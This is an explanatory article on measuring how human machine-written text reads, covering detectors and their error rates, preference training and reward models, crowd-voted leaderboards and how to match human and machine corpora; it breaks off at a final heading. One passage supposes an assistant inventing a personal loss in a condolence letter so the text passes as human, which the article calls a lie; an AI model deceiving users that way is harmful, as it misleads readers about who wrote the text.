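# How to measure whether machine-generated text reads as human-written

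## What human-like text means and how errors in telling it apart are counted

Large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, now produce stories, essays and letters that many readers cannot tell from human work. Human-likeness is how closely a machine-generated text or set of texts resembles what people write in the same situation. Researchers measure it by asking readers, staging conversations, counting features of grammar and vocabulary, and running detectors, which are programs that judge whether a machine wrote a text. The results can look contradictory, often because studies use "human-likeness" to refer to different questions.

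A very short story shows how the questions differ. Its characters live on a river island, where old tales say that a curse stops demons from crossing water. Mathin, a scornful young man, helps to build a bridge to the mainland. At the festival that follows, Mathin's hands sprout talons and the other islanders grow tails and fangs. The demons had been on the island all along. Someone who reads the story might ask:

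- Did a machine write it?
- Do readers think that a machine wrote it?
- Does it resemble human writing statistically, in such things as word choice and sentence length?
- Is it good?

The novelist Lawrence (2025), in *So ... is AI writing any good?*, posted the tale of Mathin on a blog with seven other stories about demons, and asked visitors to vote on who wrote each one and to rate it. Established fantasy authors wrote four of the stories, and ChatGPT, running GPT-5, wrote the other four. Janny Wurts, one of the novelists, wrote the tale of Mathin, but a sizeable majority of voters attributed it to AI. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reported that voters got three of the eight stories right, got three wrong, and split almost evenly on two. ChatGPT wrote the top-rated story, and its four stories also had the higher average rating. The poll was informal, and the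 stories were in a form that the novelists seldom write and that Lawrence chose because AI does best at it. Nobody measured whether Wurts's prose is statistically close to other human prose.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems, five of them by AI, and judged who had written each. The readers called the AI poems human 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the human poems. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, at 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18. With the reader and the poem held constant, each extra point of rating went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader judged the poem human. Other participants were told in advance who the author supposedly was, and those told "a poet" rated the poems 0.81 points higher than those told "an AI program". Researchers who ask the same reader about both quality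 and authorship should expect the answers to be linked, and the link alone does not show which judgment influenced the other.

Judgments of quality depend heavily on the reader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts from prompted models. The trained readers had a roughly eightfold preference for the human writing. The general readers leaned towards the AI writing, though they barely agreed with one another.

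Authorship is a separate question because it concerns how a text was produced, which the finished text may not settle. In 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing went to a story by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. Days later *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. Kundizeza denies using AI. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the prize's investigators spent a month on interviews, drafts and document timestamps, established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, and let the award stand. *The Atlantic* replied that the same detector had rated all 25 earlier winners as entirely human. The Commonwealth Foundation also relied on drafts, notes and time-stamped files when it faced similar accusations over its own story prize, according to Farook's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story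 Prize Update* (2026).

The drafts are direct evidence of who wrote the story, while the detector's score indicates what the story resembles and becomes evidence about the author only through the detector's error rates on comparable texts. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) similarly distinguishes among classifying a text as more human-like or machine-like, attributing it to a process, and certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. The claim that a machine wrote a text can also be ambiguous, because the ideas and the wording can come from different sources. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) therefore groups its documents into four categories, by whether a person or a machine supplied the ideas and whether a person or a machine wrote them up.

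Statistical resemblance can only be measured against a reference. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) defines human-likeness as fit to the pattern of linguistic features in a register, the variety of language that people use in a given situation, such as news, fiction or chat. An accurate text can still be unusual for its register. Machine editing can even make a text more likely to pass as human-written. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-generated. After ChatGPT edited the essays, the average fell to 11.6%. These figures may not hold for current detectors.

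### Base models and post-training

How closely a model's writing resembles human writing depends partly on its stage of training. Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives and may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on instructions paired with good answers, then usually apply preference training, which pushes it towards responses that people or AI raters prefer, whether or not a person would have written them.

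Post-training changes how a model writes. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the detectors that best told post-trained output from human text also showed the clearest gap between base models and their post-trained versions. Whether language models write like people can therefore be answered only for a specific model at a specific stage of training.

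### Information in the text and information a judge can use

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding, the information a text carries about its source, from readout, the information a given judge extracts. When readers perform at chance, the two kinds of writing may be the same (a failure of encoding), or the readers may have missed a difference that is there (a failure of readout). For example, if every machine-written letter in a pile had an even number of words and every human letter an odd number, readers would do no better than guess, but a ten-line program could sort the letters without error.

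A little mathematics makes this exact. Take one human source and one machine source, and draw a text from either with equal probability. The best judge that could possibly exist is right with probability

½ × (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that the two sources produce it. If the sources produce every text equally often, TV is 0 and the best judge can only toss a coin. If no text could come from both, TV is 1 and the best judge is always right. With a TV of 0.4 the ceiling is 70%. Readers who score 55% in that situation are losing 15 points in readout.

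Nobody can calculate TV for real writing, because nobody has the full distribution of what people write. Researchers instead train a program to tell human from machine text and test it on fresh texts. Its accuracy, allowing for sampling error, gives a lower bound on how much the two differ. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, readers did only modestly better than chance on answers by GPT-5, while a simple model using features such as punctuation and typing errors reached 92.5%.

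One judge who reliably tells AI text from human text proves that the two differ, but they may still differ even if any number of other judges fail. Lawrence also asked ChatGPT, in a new session, to pick out the AI stories, and it did badly too. Like the voters' failure, this result leaves open whether anything in the stories shows which ones AI wrote.

### Counting the errors

A detector typically gives each text a score. Here, scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more machine-like text. Someone must then choose a threshold, and texts that score at or above it count as machine-written. The table shows invented results for a detector that has scored 200 machine-written texts and 800 human-written ones.

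| Threshold | Machine texts flagged (of 200) | Human texts flagged (of 800) | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 120 | 95% | 15% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 16 | 80% | 2% | 94.4% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 50% | 0.5% | 89.6% |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of machine texts that the detector correctly flags. At a threshold of 0.5, that is 160 out of 200. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, here 16 out of 800. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly, here 944 out of 1,000 (160 machine texts and 784 human texts). At a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine texts.

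Accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of texts. In this pile, a judge who always answers "human" scores 80% without detecting any machine texts. If the threshold stays at 0.5 but the pile changes to 10 machine texts and 990 human ones, the detector flags 8 of the machine texts and about 20 of the human ones. Its accuracy rises to about 97.8%, but most of the texts it flags are now human-written. The detection rate and the false-positive rate stay the same because each is calculated from only one kind of text.

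AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text, with ties counting half. Say three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The machine text has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. If we plot the three rows of the table and the two corners where the detector flags nothing and everything, then join the points with straight lines, the area underneath is about 0.95.

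Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, separated human from machine text with a mean AUROC near 0.97 using only two numbers per text: how predictable its words were to a reference model, and how varied its word sequences were. AUROC does not depend on the mix of human and machine texts, but it covers all thresholds, including many that no teacher or editor would accept. Someone who can tolerate one false accusation in a thousand needs the detection rate at that false-positive rate.

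Neither error rate is much use alone, because a detector can look nearly perfect on one and do badly on the other. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, a false-positive rate of 0.02%, but with the same settings it missed about four in five of the abstracts that one model, Muse-Glimmer, had rewritten.

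A detector's false positive rate also depends on how its threshold was set. *IdeaLens* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds so that exactly 1% of 80,000 human documents were misclassified as AI. That rate was a design choice, and it could differ on human texts from another source. For detectors that return labels instead of scores, the rate depends on which labels count as AI. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level for each label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested it on essays from before the release of ChatGPT. False positives were rare for the "AI" label, but rose roughly tenfold when "Mixed" also counted as AI use and lower confidence was accepted.

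### One text or many

Tests that ask who wrote each text, one at a time, can completely miss a lack of variety, because variety is a property of a set of texts. Suppose a model answers every request for a story with the same excellent tale about a lighthouse keeper. A reader who sees it once has no reason for suspicion, but a reader who sends forty requests gets the same story forty times, which no group of forty people would produce.

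Some differences between machine and human writing can be detected only across many texts. If a model uses an ordinary word a fifth more often than people do, thousands of texts will show this clearly, but no single text could be identified as machine-written from it. Nieth and colleagues therefore compare whole collections. They measure the distance between a machine set and a human set, and compare it with the distance between two samples of human texts from the same register, because two sets of human writing never match exactly.

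### From the question to the test

| What someone wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Did a machine write this particular text? | Drafts, timestamps and an interview with the writer; a detector only as supporting evidence, with its false-positive rate on similar human texts |
| Do readers take the text for human? | Judgments by the relevant kind of reader, who sees human and machine texts without labels |
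| Can a model pass as a person in conversation? | Live chats in which judges do not know whether they face a person or a machine |
| Does the text carry any trace of a machine? | The strongest available detector, with AUROC and the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate |
| Does a model write like people in a given register, and with as much variety? | A comparison of linguistic features between sets of texts, with a human-to-human distance as the yardstick |
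| Which of several models reads as most human? | A benchmark that uses one judge and one set of prompts for all of them |
| Has post-training changed the writing? | The same measure on the base model, the post-trained model and human texts |
| Is the writing good? | Ratings that hide the source, with a description of who the raters are |

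## What preference training rewards and what standard assistant benchmarks measure

The common tests on which developers publish scores for their assistants do not show how human a model's writing is. They developed alongside preference training and measure much the same thing, whether one response is better than another. Both responses are usually machine-generated.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

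Preference training starts with a prompt, x, and two responses to it. A rater, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. The chosen response is labeled y_w (the winner) and the other y_l (the loser). Developers collect thousands of these choices, sometimes hundreds of thousands.

They then train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual method assumes that the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

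P(rater chooses y_w) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of −2 gives 12%. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimizing this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every reward would not change it, and a reward has no absolute meaning.

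In the last step, developers train the language model to write responses that earn high rewards. A model that chased reward alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to like, so they subtract a penalty for drifting. The model maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from π_ref by averaging log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that π writes. It is zero when each response is as likely under π as under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

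The reference is a language model that has usually already been through supervised post-training. The penalty therefore keeps the new model close to the reference model, and close to human writing only to the extent that the reference model was. No term in the formula measures whether a response seems human-written, so sounding human raises the reward only if the raters preferred responses that sound human.

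The formula has an exact solution, which training approximates. The best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The numbers in this example are invented. A model can phrase a sentence in two ways, A and B, and the reference model uses each half of the time. The reward is 0.2 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.1. The odds of A against B start at 1 to 1, and the solution multiplies them by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The trained model therefore uses A 88% of the time (7.4 / 8.4). The table compares this share with two others.

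| Share of A | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 88% | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.143 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.131 |

With a reward gap of 0.2, raters with this taste would choose A over B only 55% of the time, since σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55. The model uses A 88% of the time because β is small. With β at 1, it would use A 55% of the time, matching the raters' choices.

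Suppose people also use each phrasing half of the time. The best possible judge could then tell the model from a person with 69% accuracy after seeing one such choice, and with about 92% accuracy after seeing ten independent choices of the same kind in one text. This is possible even though no rater asked for machine-like writing and none of the ten choices is wrong or awkward.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that rearranges the solution above so that the language model can learn directly from the raters' choices. This method has the same target and produces the same amplification.

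### A phrase that raters slightly favour

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of amplification in "rather than" and similar contrasts, which make a claim by rejecting an alternative. Reviewers in their field, natural language processing (NLP), had begun to complain about the habit. "Rather than" appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 0.993 times per 1,000 words in 1,821 papers from 2026, about a sevenfold increase.

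Nobody knows how much of the 2026 papers a machine wrote, so the team also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In 200 real papers from 2019, the phrase appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words. It appeared 0.08 times per 1,000 words in the versions written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 1.98 times in those written by the much newer GPT-6-sol, which used it at least once in every paper.

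The team examined four public datasets of preference choices to find out whether raters like the phrase. They recorded which response in each pair contained it. They then estimated how much the phrase changed the odds of a response being chosen, holding length constant, and expressed this as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect.

| Dataset | Rater | Pairs | "rather than" | "not only … but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
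| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 7,000 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 22,000 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

The human raters favoured "rather than" more than the AI raters did. The HelpSteer3 figure of 1.24 means that, of two otherwise evenly matched responses, raters would choose the one with the phrase 55% of the time. This is the same rate as in the invented example, and a reward model that learned it accurately would assign a reward gap of about 0.2 between the two responses. This is only a correlation, though, because responses that contain "rather than" may also be more careful or better argued, and raters may have liked them for that.

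A second experiment changed only the "rather than" clause in 424 sentences from real papers. The team made two altered versions of each sentence, one without the clause and one with a neutral clause of the same length in its place, and four open reward models scored all three. The original scored higher than the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The neutral clause produced 54% to 70% of the average gain, so more than half of the gain came from the added words alone. The original still scored higher than the neutral version in 67% to 71% of cases. The four models belong to one family, and because each sentence had only one neutral clause, the test cannot separate the effect of the contrastive form from that of the clause's content.

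The most direct test, however, showed that preference training does not always produce the habit. Researchers asked copies of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, to write papers, using copies its developers had released from successive stages of post-training. For the 2019 titles, the rates were 0.04 per 1,000 words after the supervised stage, 0.09 after preference training and 0.04 in the final model, all close to the human authors' 0.07. For the 2026 titles, the rate was highest before preference training, at 0.44, and fell to 0.22 after it. The test is weak because these copies wrote short papers with few instances of the phrase, and the raters behind Tülu's own data barely favoured it. Commercial models that have the habit would make a better test, but their developers keep the intermediate copies private.

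If preference training is why models overuse "rather than", work by Zamaraeva and colleagues suggests that nobody caught it because people comparing two short answers see the phrase only once or twice, too rarely to judge how annoying it becomes over a whole paper. Two of the team, both experienced reviewers, labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which year or paper each came from. One found 11.5% of the uses in a random sample from 2026 annoying, compared with 1.6% for 2019. The other's figures were 8.3% and zero. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but the chance of annoying either reviewer grows with each use. If each use independently annoys a reader with probability p, a paper with k uses has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of annoying them at least once. At the first reviewer's rate of 11.5%, that chance is 52% for a paper with six uses, the median for 2026.

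### Helpful, honest and harmless

Raters' choices depend on the criteria they apply. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that a general assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Roughly, it should do what the user needs, give accurate information and admit uncertainty, and decline to help with dangerous acts. Zamaraeva and colleagues trace the criteria in later preference datasets to these aims. The AI judge behind the Tülu 3 mixture, for instance, rated helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not whether the response sounded like a person.

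Aims that concern content can still change a model's style. UltraFeedback contains 256,000 responses from models that were each given a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as helpfulness or honesty. Because the choice was random, differences in wording are effects of the instruction. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, and cut the odds of "not only … but" by 32%. An instruction to state a confidence level did not raise the odds of any of these forms. The models date from 2023, the effect on "rather than" is small, and nobody has shown that training a model for honesty has the same effect as asking for it in a prompt.

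The same aims shaped the standard evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it examines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise win rate, as in AlpacaEval | A model's response beside another model's response to the same prompt | Share of prompts on which a judge prefers the first model |
| Crowd vote, as in Chatbot Arena | Responses from two unnamed models to a visitor's prompt | A rating fitted to the votes |
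| Reward-model accuracy, as in RewardBench | The rewards given to a chosen and a rejected response | Share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward |
| Harm test | Responses to dangerous requests | Share of responses that give the help requested |
| Refusal test | Responses to harmless requests, often ones that look dangerous | Share of responses that refuse |

A model could get perfect scores on the last two while writing clipped, telegraphic prose. The first two are more relevant, since readers may well enjoy prose that sounds human, but a win over another model doesn't show how close either model's writing is to human writing.

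Adding human-written responses to the comparison would be of limited help. If a model wrote exactly as people do, a judge who did not know the sources would prefer its text half of the time. A 90% win rate against human writers would therefore show that the model writes differently from them. Above 50%, a higher preference score means less resemblance to human writing, at least in the qualities the judge responds to.

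### Crowd-voted leaderboards and style control

On Chatbot Arena, a public site that opened in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, reads two responses and votes before learning which models wrote them. The operators then fit a strength, s, to each model with the same function that reward models use:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Voters have tastes in presentation as well as in content. Earlier studies that Zamaraeva and colleagues review found that raters and reward models favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. Much of the measured gain from preference training came from longer responses. A model could climb a leaderboard this way without giving better answers, so the operators introduced style control, which adds the style of each response to the formula:

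P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × (z_A − z_B))

In this version, z is a set of measured features, such as length and the number of headings, list items and bold phrases, and γ is how much voters like each of them. The strength s then estimates how well a model would do if both responses matched on those features. The odds ratios for "rather than" came from the same kind of calculation, with length held constant.

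Style control stops a model from winning votes by using bullet points. But it deliberately removes style from the score, and style is a large part of what makes text sound human or machine-made. This is a drawback for anyone measuring how human a model sounds. The correction also covers only the features someone chose to count. A correction for "rather than" alone would have recorded an improvement when GPT-6-sol revised its papers on the 2019 topics after a critical review. The rate of that phrase fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, but the rate of the pattern "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77.

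### Taste among texts without errors

Reward models are good at detecting mistakes. They reach 95% accuracy on RewardBench, where the worse response often contains a factual error or a safety violation. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines how they perform when the responses contain no such mistakes.

WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, from 20 models answering creative prompts. The prompts cover 51 kinds of writing, from eulogies to advertising slogans. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious errors or for ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, with 3 for creative work fit to publish, 2 for competent but predictable work and 1 for correct but formulaic work. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the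 scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart. The matching for length was loose, since the preferred English responses varied three times as much in length as the others.

Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, picked the annotators' choice in 52.7% of cases on average (guessing would give 50%). Two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving out one of the two raises the average only to 53.5%. Fourteen general-purpose language models used as judges did about as badly, at 53.9%.

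Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score did better, but unevenly. One of them scored 81.8% on the English pairs, the paper's headline figure, and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Scores also varied widely by genre. One standard model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. However, nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably has about eleven pairs, too few to support a firm conclusion.

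If the reward models used in training resemble the standard ones tested on WritingPreferenceBench, they can barely distinguish inventive writing from formulaic writing when both are correct. Training with them would then do little to discourage formulaic writing, while still slightly rewarding length and favoured phrases. The benchmark cannot show whether reward models recognize human writing, because machines wrote every response in it.

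### Readers who prefer the machine's stories

An experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University offers evidence against the assumption that readers like human writing best, so better raters may not solve the problem. They recruited 1,682 adults, each of whom read one of six short stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on comparable themes. The researchers told each participant, sometimes falsely, whether a person or an AI had written the story.

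Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reported that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones. But readers thought better of a story when they believed that a person wrote it. AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

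The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Bot or not*, describes two further experiments, in which 905 other adults read both kinds of story and guessed the origin of each. They did no better than chance. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI guessed better, while expertise in fiction made no difference. In *News Summary*, Holloway sensibly infers that the stories differ perceptibly, but that people immersed in literature do not generally notice the differences.

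The ratings support this too, since something in the AI stories led raters to score them higher. But with only three stories on each side, the difference may be specific to those stories, and three other human authors might have scored higher than the AI. Holloway reports speculation that many readers prefer clarity and simplicity to nuance. If so, a model trained on those readers' ratings would be very different from one trained on the ratings of people like the graduate-trained writers described earlier, who preferred expert human prose.

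Preference training on choices like those of the Villanova readers would reward whatever made the AI stories more appealing. That may be good for readers, but it would not train a model to write more like the human stories.

### Whether an assistant should read as human

Developers don't have to want an assistant that sounds human. Someone who needs to reset a router is better off with six numbered steps than with the paragraph a friend would write. In an experiment in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants compared human and AI texts and found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time. Making the AI texts more like the human ones might well have made them harder to read.

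Readers care who wrote what they are reading. Justin Berg and colleagues ran 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Participants who believed AI was involved found a piece less authentic and enjoyed it less, even when the words were identical. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced this effect, including humanizing the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration.

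Language models, like people, are biased toward text labeled as human-written. *Everyone prefers human writers even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025) describes a test in which 556 people and a panel of models judged which of two texts better captured a given style. When the experimenters swapped the human and AI labels, the same text got significantly different ratings. Anyone using an LLM to judge writing should therefore hide the source from it, as they would from a person.

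A reader may reasonably want to know whether anyone lived through the grief in a poem or will stand behind the advice in a letter. These results may therefore reflect more than prejudice, even though only the label changed. A model that passes as a person gets its higher rating because readers falsely believe a person wrote the text, and it is hard to call such an assistant honest, even if its sentences are accurate.

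There are still good reasons to want human-sounding text. Someone who asks for help with a condolence letter will sign it, so they want sentences they could have written. A novelist who asks for dialogue wants it to sound like people talking. A formula that nobody minds in one answer can become tiresome across a whole literature, as the NLP reviewers found.

Much of this dispute conflates the requirement that a text read naturally with the requirement that it pass as a person's work. Reading naturally depends on the prose, and a reader can judge it while knowing that a machine wrote the text, whereas passing depends on what the reader believes about the author. Suppose the assistant made up the line "I lost my own father last spring" in the draft condolence letter. The line is a lie that helps the letter pass. Without it, the letter may read just as naturally, and a user who knows where the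 draft came from has not been deceived.

A text can also pass as human-written and still annoy readers. Zamaraeva and colleagues asked two readers who had taken no part in the annoyance labelling to guess who wrote short passages from the papers. Neither could tell the GPT-written passages from human-written ones from 2019, though both tended to attribute passages containing "rather than" to a machine. The two reviewers who did the labelling found 12% and 15% of GPT-6-sol's uses of "rather than" annoying.

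Readers confuse the two qualities. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants tended to assume that the more readable text of a pair was the human one, although they usually found the AI text more readable. Those who got feedback on their answers partly unlearned this assumption. Judgments of quality and authorship were also linked in the poetry experiment, so it is safer to ask separate groups about each. One group is told that a machine wrote everything and rates how natural the prose is. The other sees unlabelled human and machine texts and guesses whether a person or a machine wrote each one.

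## Choosing the human and machine texts to compare

The result of a human-likeness test can depend on which human and machine texts it compares. In a 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of the passages that language models wrote from a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". When the same models wrote on the same topics in the style of a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%.

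### The human texts

Researchers usually make sure that human texts are human by using old ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so earlier writing is very unlikely to contain a language model's work. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors, split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. A coding agent copied the blog posts and stories from snapshots saved before 2022 by the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. It then checked each passage against the wording and date of its source.

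A detector's makers may have trained it on the old texts used for comparison, which would make it seem to mistake human writing for machine writing less often than it does on new texts. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection*, add that people may pick up habits from the machine text they read. A baseline from 2019 would then no longer describe how people write.

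The alternative is to record people as they write. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write, sometimes with an AI's help, in an editor that logged every insertion and deletion. The researchers threw out any text into which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere, which left 362 of the 452 texts.

The human baseline also varies with register. Bevendorff and colleagues found that three-character sequences were much less varied in human-written student essays than in human-written news articles. A detector trained on this measure using only news would have classified the essays as machine-written. Mixing registers can also hide differences between human and machine texts. Machine texts had clearly longer words than human texts in collections with only one or two registers, but the difference was negligible in large mixed collections.

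The writers' skill matters for the same reason. Epoch AI chose well-known authors, so its false-positive rates may not hold for schoolchildren or people writing in a second language.

Texts by many authors are also better than many texts by a few, because a detector that misjudges one passage by an author may well misjudge the others. Pangram flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. If these passages were independent, its false-positive rate on such texts would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If an author's five passages always got the same verdict, the test would be equivalent to one with only 99 independent passages, and the limit would be about 3%. The actual limit is between these two figures.

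### The machine texts

A model's everyday name is not enough to identify it, since developers update models and withdraw old ones. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (*AI Brown and AI Koditex*, 2025) wanted to include the original GPT-3 in a collection of machine texts, but it was already unavailable, probably permanently. They saved the full responses of the models they could access, with exact version names and dates.

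The prompt includes any standing instructions hidden from the user and any persona prompt, which tells the model what kind of person to write as. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 7% of the time under a copy of ChatGPT's instructions, but never refused at the same sampling setting when given a short instruction to continue an English text.

Sampling settings control how a model picks each word from the probabilities it has calculated. The best known is temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If only two words are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. The more likely word rises to 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 67% at 2. As T approaches 0, its probability approaches 100%.

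In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) ran one small model on the same 2,000 prompts under 37 sampling settings. One of their measures, MTLD, is roughly the number of words a text runs before repetition brings the share of distinct words below 72%. The human texts scored 95, while the model scored 28 at a temperature of 0.5, 121 at 1 and 685 at 1.1. At higher temperatures, the model produced nonsense. Detector scores also changed sharply with the settings. Some settings exclude unlikely words, which makes the text more fluent, but Garcés Arias and colleagues argue that this also makes it less like human writing.

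The number of texts to generate per prompt depends on what is being measured. One text from each of many prompts is enough to estimate an average. Measuring variety requires several texts from the same prompt, generated at a temperature above 0, because at 0 the model writes nearly the same text each time.

### Three ways of matching

If the human texts are about gardening and the machine texts are about tax, almost any judge can tell them apart by topic. Researchers have three common ways to make the two sets more similar.

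| Method | What the model receives | What it controls | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | A topic or a summary | Subject, and with a summary much of the content | The model picks its own form and audience |
| Continuation | The opening of a human text | Subject, register and the author's voice at the start | The text drifts, loops or borrows from the opening |
| Imitation | Samples of an author's writing | Individual style, as far as the model can catch it | The model copies the samples |

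If a prompt gives only a short topic, the model chooses most of the content, so the human and machine texts may differ for reasons unrelated to style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) instead prompted models with summaries of human texts, and one of their results shows how well content can identify an author. They trained programs to pick the author of a news article from among 50 journalists, then tested them on articles that included some written by models that had seen only a summary of a journalist's article. For these, that journalist was still among the programs' top five guesses at least 84% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, probably because the journalists covered different subjects.

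Having a model continue a human text matches the human and machine texts more closely. Milička and colleagues took 500 texts from BE21, a collection of British English in many registers, and had models continue each one from its first 500 words. The rest of the human text, about 1,500 words, was used for comparison. The resulting collection, AI Brown, covers 13 models. AI Koditex uses the same method with 676 Czech texts.

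The method suits base models, but assistants tended to summarize or discuss the opening unless they were instructed to continue the text. The string "a testament to the" appears 163 times per million words in AI Brown and never in BE21, and it is rare in the base models' texts. Topic probably doesn't explain the difference, since both sets began with the same openings.

The opening can also affect how a judge classifies the rest of a text. Wang and colleagues gave models five samples of an author's writing, with or without the first words of the text to be written. When the models were given those words, GPTZero classified more of the machine-written text as human in all four registers. For Reddit posts, the share rose from 11% to 22%.

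Imitating a particular writer is the hardest test for a detector, but an imitation that seems successful may be plagiarized. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models samples of writing by 100 Amazon reviewers and had them imitate each reviewer, always on a kind of product that the samples did not cover. They used a network that places texts by the same author close together, and counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the samples as the reviewer's own work typically is.

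Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, and no other model exceeded 2.5%. But 743 sentences in Gemini's reviews matched the samples exactly, while a comparison between each reviewer's own texts found 58 matches. A longer prompt that strongly forbade copying reduced Gemini's count only to 690. Anyone who uses imitation should therefore count the sentences and phrases that the machine text shares with the samples, and compare that count with how often the author repeats themselves.

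### Details that give the answer away

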